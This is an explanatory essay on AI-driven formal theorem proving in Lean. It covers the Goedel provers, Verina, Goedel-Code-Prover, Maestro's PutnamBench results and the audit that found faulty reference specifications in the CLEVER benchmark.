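Many researchers combine formal and informal reasoning. A general model first works out a proof in ordinary language and divides it into smaller claims. It states each claim in Lean, tries to prove it, and uses Lean's error messages to repair what fails. Lean's kernel then checks the assembled proof. An early system of this kind, *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, turned an informal proof into a formal outline in the proof assistant Isabelle, with gaps that a prover then tried to fill.

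Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, take a similar view of what Lean is for. They observe that language models are getting better at mathematics but are too unreliable to be fully useful in research, so they have the models write formal proofs and test this approach on open problems. Chaudhuri, Yang's co-author on the position paper, is also an author of this one.

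The position paper argues both that models should learn from a formal system's feedback and that a formal system should check the results. A general model that learned mathematics from prose and writes Lean only at the end uses the formal system for checking but not for learning. If such models succeed, that would support formal checking but weaken the case for provers trained mainly on formal proofs, such as ReProver.

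Yang and colleagues wanted to go further, to level 3 of their scale for ordinary language, where a model would decide as it worked which parts of an argument to formalize and which to leave in prose. This would suit problems that are hard to formalize completely, but in 2024 they knew of no system that could do it. The result would not be a complete formal proof, so someone would still have to read the prose and check how it connected to the formal parts.

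### What the disagreement turns on

Yang and colleagues hope to overcome the shortage of formal data by translating existing mathematics, generating new theorems, and transferring skills from other proof assistants and ordinary code. A sceptic can point to Yang and colleagues' own remarks about shrinking gains. Researchers could settle this by checking whether provers keep improving as machine-made training data grows, particularly in fields with little human-written material. Another rise in olympiad scores would be weak evidence because olympiad problems are plentiful.

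If a model could reliably judge proofs in prose, much of the need for Lean would disappear. Many mathematicians already ask language models to check their work, and Google has built a system, Aletheia, that includes a component for verifying mathematical text. But Nature reports that language models still miss many errors and flag some that don't exist, and that researchers consider translation into Lean safer. Human judgement is also imperfect. Ju and Dong describe a 2004 paper that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, retracted only in 2023, 17 years after a mathematician found a counterexample to its main result. A good test of a model would be to formalize proofs it has approved and count how many contain errors that cannot be repaired.

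It is less clear that specialised provers are needed, and Yang and colleagues expected specialists and generalists to coexist. A generalist can connect distant fields, as Andrew Wiles did in proving Fermat's Last Theorem, while a specialist such as AlphaGeometry, DeepMind's system for olympiad geometry, can exploit the peculiarities of one field. A system can also combine specialised and general parts. *Turing Agent* (Hu, 2026) describes software built specifically for formalizing research-level mathematics, but the software runs on general-purpose models. The fairest comparison would test a specialised prover and a general model on the same new problems, with the same computing budget and access to Lean.

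The hardest problem for formal reasoning is ensuring that a formal statement captures what its author meant. For example, n − 1 never equals n in ordinary arithmetic, but a careless translation of this claim into Lean can be false, because subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, making 0 − 1 equal to 0. Murphy and colleagues could grade translations of Euclid against versions written by experts, but new research has no such versions. Ju and Dong describe a common substitute, in which a language model translates the formal statement back into English and compares it with the original, but the model may miss subtle differences.

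So the formal approach still needs informal judgement, though usually about much less text, a statement and its definitions instead of a whole proof. How much this helps depends on how often translators get the statement right, which experts can measure by reading samples. Hu reports faithful formalization in about 57–62% of cases on a benchmark in theoretical computer science.

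## What the later provers and code benchmarks show

### More formal mathematics to learn from

The first Goedel-Prover (2025) tested the position paper's suggestion that machine translation could make up for the shortage of formal mathematics. Yong Lin and Shange Tang led the work, and Yang was one of eleven authors. The team used autoformalization to produce 1.64 million Lean statements, which Yang describes on his homepage as the key to the system. The prover solved 57.6% of the olympiad-style problems in MiniF2F when given 32 attempts at each (pass@32).

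Producing statements in quantity made them less accurate. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that people checked a sample of the unsolved statements and found that more than 80% were wrong translations, so much of what had looked like hard practice material was faulty.

Yang was a co-author of the second version but not a core contributor. For this version, the team trained a better translator and generated problems at the right level for the model in two ways. First, when a proof attempt failed, they used a Lean tactic to extract its unfinished goals, which are often easier theorems. Some of these goals are false, so the team also added their negations. Second, they had a general model, Qwen3-32B, write easier versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones in ordinary language, which the translator then put into Lean.

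The prover also learned to correct its own proofs. When Lean rejects one, the prover receives the error messages and tries again, up to two more times.

| Model | MiniF2F at pass@32 |
|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671 billion parameters) | 82.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (8 billion) | 84.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32 billion) | 88.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32 billion) with self-correction | 90.4% |

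The larger model also solved 86 of the 644 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, with 184 attempts per problem. DeepSeek's much bigger model had solved 47 with 1,024 attempts per problem.

These are good results for small models, but they depended on help from large ones. The first training proofs came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, including the 671-billion-parameter version, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 50,000 translations to start off the translator. Too much changed between the two Goedel provers to tell from the scores how much the graded problems contributed. The results are also all in competition mathematics, so they don't show whether the same method would work in a field with few human-written problems.

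By late 2026 the shortage was easing because AI could formalize existing mathematics at scale, which was only a hope in the 2024 position paper. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI, a Meta paper in May that claimed to formalize 26 textbooks was full of errors. But in September, Anthropic used a swarm of AI agents to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. By November the company could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math then formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

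### Proofs that nobody can read

Provers trained with reinforcement learning often write proofs that the kernel verifies as correct but that are very long and hard to follow. A mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true learns little from them.

ProofOptimizer, a 2025 project from Yang's time at Meta with Alex Gu as first author, trains a model to shorten such proofs. It needs no human examples of good simplification because Lean can check that a shorter version still proves the theorem, and a program can measure its length. Yang reports reductions of up to 87% on MiniF2F and up to 57% on PutnamBench. Removing dead ends and repetition is a sensible place to start, but length is only a rough measure of clarity, since a short proof that relies on one powerful automatic tactic may explain nothing.

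### What a Verina task contains

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, supplied the missing benchmark for generating code and specifications together, with 189 tasks in Lean. Zhe Ye and Zhengxu Yan at Berkeley headed the author list, and Yang and Dawn Song were the last two authors. One of the simpler tasks is to remove an item from an array:

| Part | In this task |
|---|---|
| Description | Remove the element at position k from an array of integers |
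| Code | A Lean function that returns the new array |
| Precondition | k is smaller than the array's length |
| Postcondition | The result is one element shorter, everything before position k is unchanged, and everything after it has moved one place left |
| Proof | For every input that meets the precondition, the code's output meets the postcondition |

A benchmark can require a model to write any of these parts, or all of them from the description alone. Code is easy to test and Lean checks the proof, but specifications are harder to grade. Ye and colleagues compare a model's specification with their own, partly by theorem proving and partly by testing it on right and wrong answers. For example, removing the element at position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], counting from 0, should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. A specification that left out the last part of the postcondition would also accept [1, 2, 4, 4],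 so testing it on that wrong answer would reveal the omission.

OpenAI's o3, the best general model tested, wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks and a correct specification for 52.3%. It produced a valid proof for only 4.9%, with one attempt per task. Goedel-Prover-V2 did best among the specialised provers, at 11.2%. It scored 88.1% on MiniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, but the extra attempts are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

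Li and colleagues suggest three reasons why skill in mathematics transfers poorly to code. Models have trained on many explanations of mathematical proofs but almost none of proofs that a program is correct. Each program also defines its own functions, and no library has theorems about them. Finally, proofs about lists and machine integers need different tactics from proofs about real numbers.

### Splitting a proof about a program

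Goedel-Code-Prover, which Li and colleagues released in March 2026, is their answer. It is an 8-billion-parameter model that breaks a goal into lemmas before it tries to prove anything:

1. The model proposes some lemmas, along with a proof of the original goal that uses them.
2. Lean checks that proof, treating the lemmas as given.
3. A testing tool tries each lemma on up to 1,000 random inputs and rejects the whole proposal if any lemma fails.
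4. The system scores the split by how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal. It can then split the largest remaining piece again.
5. The model writes a proof for each remaining lemma and revises it using Lean's error messages.

Step 3 matters because a false lemma can make step 2 trivial. If a lemma says a list is both empty and of positive length, anything follows from it, but the lemma itself can't be proved. Random testing can miss a false lemma. This wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because Lean still has to verify every piece.

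For the score, Li and colleagues measure the size d of a statement by counting its logical and program operators. In the example of the function that finds the one number appearing once in a list, the goal has size 18. One lemma, of size 7, states that filtering the list for the unique number leaves exactly one item. Another, of size 8, states that filtering for any other number in the list leaves two. The system combines the lemma sizes into a single figure that stays close to the largest of them, and compares it with the size of the goal:

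d̄ = T · log(e^(7/T) + e^(8/T)), score = 1 − d̄/18

T controls how much the smaller lemmas count. With T = 1, for illustration, d̄ is about 8.3 and the score about 0.54. If the lemmas are no simpler than the goal, or if either check fails, the score is 0. The same score rewards the model in training and ranks its proposals when it is in use. (The published proof of this example has six lemmas and runs to more than 130 lines, for a function that a first-year student could write.)

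The system proved 62.0% of 427 tasks from three benchmarks, including Verina. The strongest baseline, BFS-Prover-V2, proved 23.8%, but Li and colleagues did not equalise the computing effort. Their system had 30 minutes per run, with up to 128 rounds of splitting and 128 rounds of repair for each lemma, and could make several runs in parallel. The baselines had 128 independent attempts.

Training a specialist model helped, but a large part of the improvement came from Li and colleagues' splitting procedure, which also works with other models. GPT-OSS-120B, a general open model, proved 20.1% of the Verina tasks when it wrote whole proofs and 44.9% when it was used in the procedure, with no extra training. Two stronger general models sharing the work reached 54.4%, and the trained specialist reached 68.8%.

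### General models overtake the specialists

In 2026 general models overtook specialized provers. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon Web Services and two universities that runs on general models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Yang was not involved. Several agents work on different lemmas at once. An agent that fails must report what it tried and why it got stuck, and a coordinating agent can then change the plan at any level. On one algebra problem, the coordinator traced two failures to an early choice of curve and discarded 22 lemmas, 19 of them already proved. The new plan succeeded within an hour and a half.

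By October 2026 Maestro had solved 669 of the 672 problems then in PutnamBench. The comparison with Yang's co-authored provers is stark:

| Benchmark | Goedel provers | Claude Code with Opus 5 | Maestro with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 86 of 644 (Goedel-Prover-V2) | 667 of 672 | 669 of 672 |
| Verina | 130 of 189 (Goedel-Code-Prover) | 189 | 189 |
| AlgoVeri, a set of classical algorithms | 48 of 77 (Goedel-Code-Prover) | 69 | 76 |

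This isn't a controlled test, because the models differ enormously in size and budget. On the two code benchmarks, the general models also wrote their own programs to fit a given specification, whereas Goedel-Code-Prover had to verify programs it was given. But these differences don't easily explain the results in the middle column. Claude Code is an ordinary coding agent, and with some instructions and tools for Lean it did almost as well on PutnamBench as the elaborate system built around the same model. Maestro's coordination helped mainly on harder material. Of 48 theorems from recent research papers, Opus 5 proved 19 alone and 34 with Maestro.

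Other groups found much the same. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, also reached 669 of 672 with an off-the-shelf model and no further training. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, built a simple prover to find out which parts matter. The largest gain came from letting a general model see Lean's errors and revise its proof. They note that a few years ago general models wrote Lean badly, so training specifically on Lean was often necessary, but that recent models have closed much of that gap. Several members of the Goedel-Prover-V2 team have also switched to a general model. Their later system, Goedel-Architect, runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and solved 597 PutnamBench problems.

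Formal checking now works for proofs too long for people to check with confidence. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem came to about 13 million lines of code. A computer can verify every step, though no referee could read that much code. Quanta Magazine also describes Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Helfgott announced the proof in 2013 and later had to repair it, and it grew to more than 500 pages. A formal verification was complete by 10 November 2026.

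Both cases support formal checking, because mathematicians have good reason to distrust a very long argument, whether a person or a machine wrote it. But the success of general models is evidence against the idea that serious mathematics needs a small prover like ReProver, trained mostly on formal proofs. The position paper did not depend on that idea, and it also argued for combining formal and informal reasoning.

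Yang's case for learning from a formal system is harder to judge from outside, because AI companies don't publish everything their models train on. That training may include a great deal of practice with Lean's feedback. If so, the general models' success would partly support his case, though in a much larger model. Small provers also keep a practical advantage, since a university can run and modify an 8-billion-parameter model on its own machines.

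Software is not finished either. Because the existing benchmarks were nearly used up, Ganguly and colleagues generated harder tasks from programs in Rust, a language for fast, low-level code. There a proof has to deal with integer overflow, array bounds and data that changes in place. Their system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements within 30 minutes each. (The generator also writes some properties that are meant to be false, so an unproved statement isn't always a failure.)

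### Valid proofs of the wrong specification

Two of the three PutnamBench problems that Maestro did not prove are false as written in Lean. In one, the goal is to prove that f(1/2) is irrational, but the formal statement contains `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1)/2. Maestro proved that the resulting statement is false.

An error like that eventually comes to light, because no one can prove a false statement. There is no such warning when a specification is too weak, because a prover can still prove it.

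*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters), which first appeared in May 2026, shows how common the problem can be. It audits CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming tasks that Yang's collaborators Yisong Yue and Swarat Chaudhuri helped create. In each task, a model must turn an English description into a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification written by a person. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. Sosso and colleagues ran three AI agents on every task and asked them to explain each failure.

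They found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. One, for a function meant to encrypt a message, described decryption. Another, for a function meant to remove vowels from a text, was missing a pair of brackets, so a program that always returns an empty text would satisfy it. In 15 cases the reference joined the precondition and postcondition with "and" instead of "implies". Such a specification requires every input to be valid, which no program can ensure.

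Sosso and colleagues sent the full audit to CLEVER's creators, who reviewed each finding and accepted them all. They are including the corrections in the next release.

The kernel worked correctly throughout. Depending on the agent, between 24 and 34 of the faulty tasks still ended with a program and a valid proof that it met the reference specification. Claude produced both for 13 of the 17 tasks whose specification was too weak, but for only 21 of the other 64 faulty tasks. (These counts include one more task, where the fault was in a helper function.) Trying to prove a program correct is therefore a poor way to notice that its specification is too weak.

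The audit also matters for Goedel-Code-Prover's score, because 161 of the 427 tasks it was tested on came from CLEVER. It proved 87 of those (54.0%), but the audit found only 80 sound specifications in CLEVER. If both teams used the same version of the benchmark, at least seven of the 87 proofs certify a program against a faulty specification. Verina seems to have fewer faults. In a smaller, earlier test, Sosso and colleagues' provers exposed six faulty entries among its 189, some of them with errors in the code.

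Comparing two specifications written independently from the same description exposed most of CLEVER's faults. This catches slips such as a missing bracket, but it can't always determine which specification is right. In 13 tasks, the agent's version and the reference were both reasonable readings of the English but differed, for example, on whether a filtered list has to keep its original order.

A similar case arose in Maestro with a standard network flow algorithm. The specification and the textbook definition handled duplicate connections differently. Claude wrote the textbook algorithm, which passed every test, and the mismatch appeared only when part of the proof failed. Li, Shui and colleagues present this as proof catching a bug that testing missed. Maestro changed the program to fit the specification, but someone who wanted the textbook algorithm might have preferred to change the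 specification.
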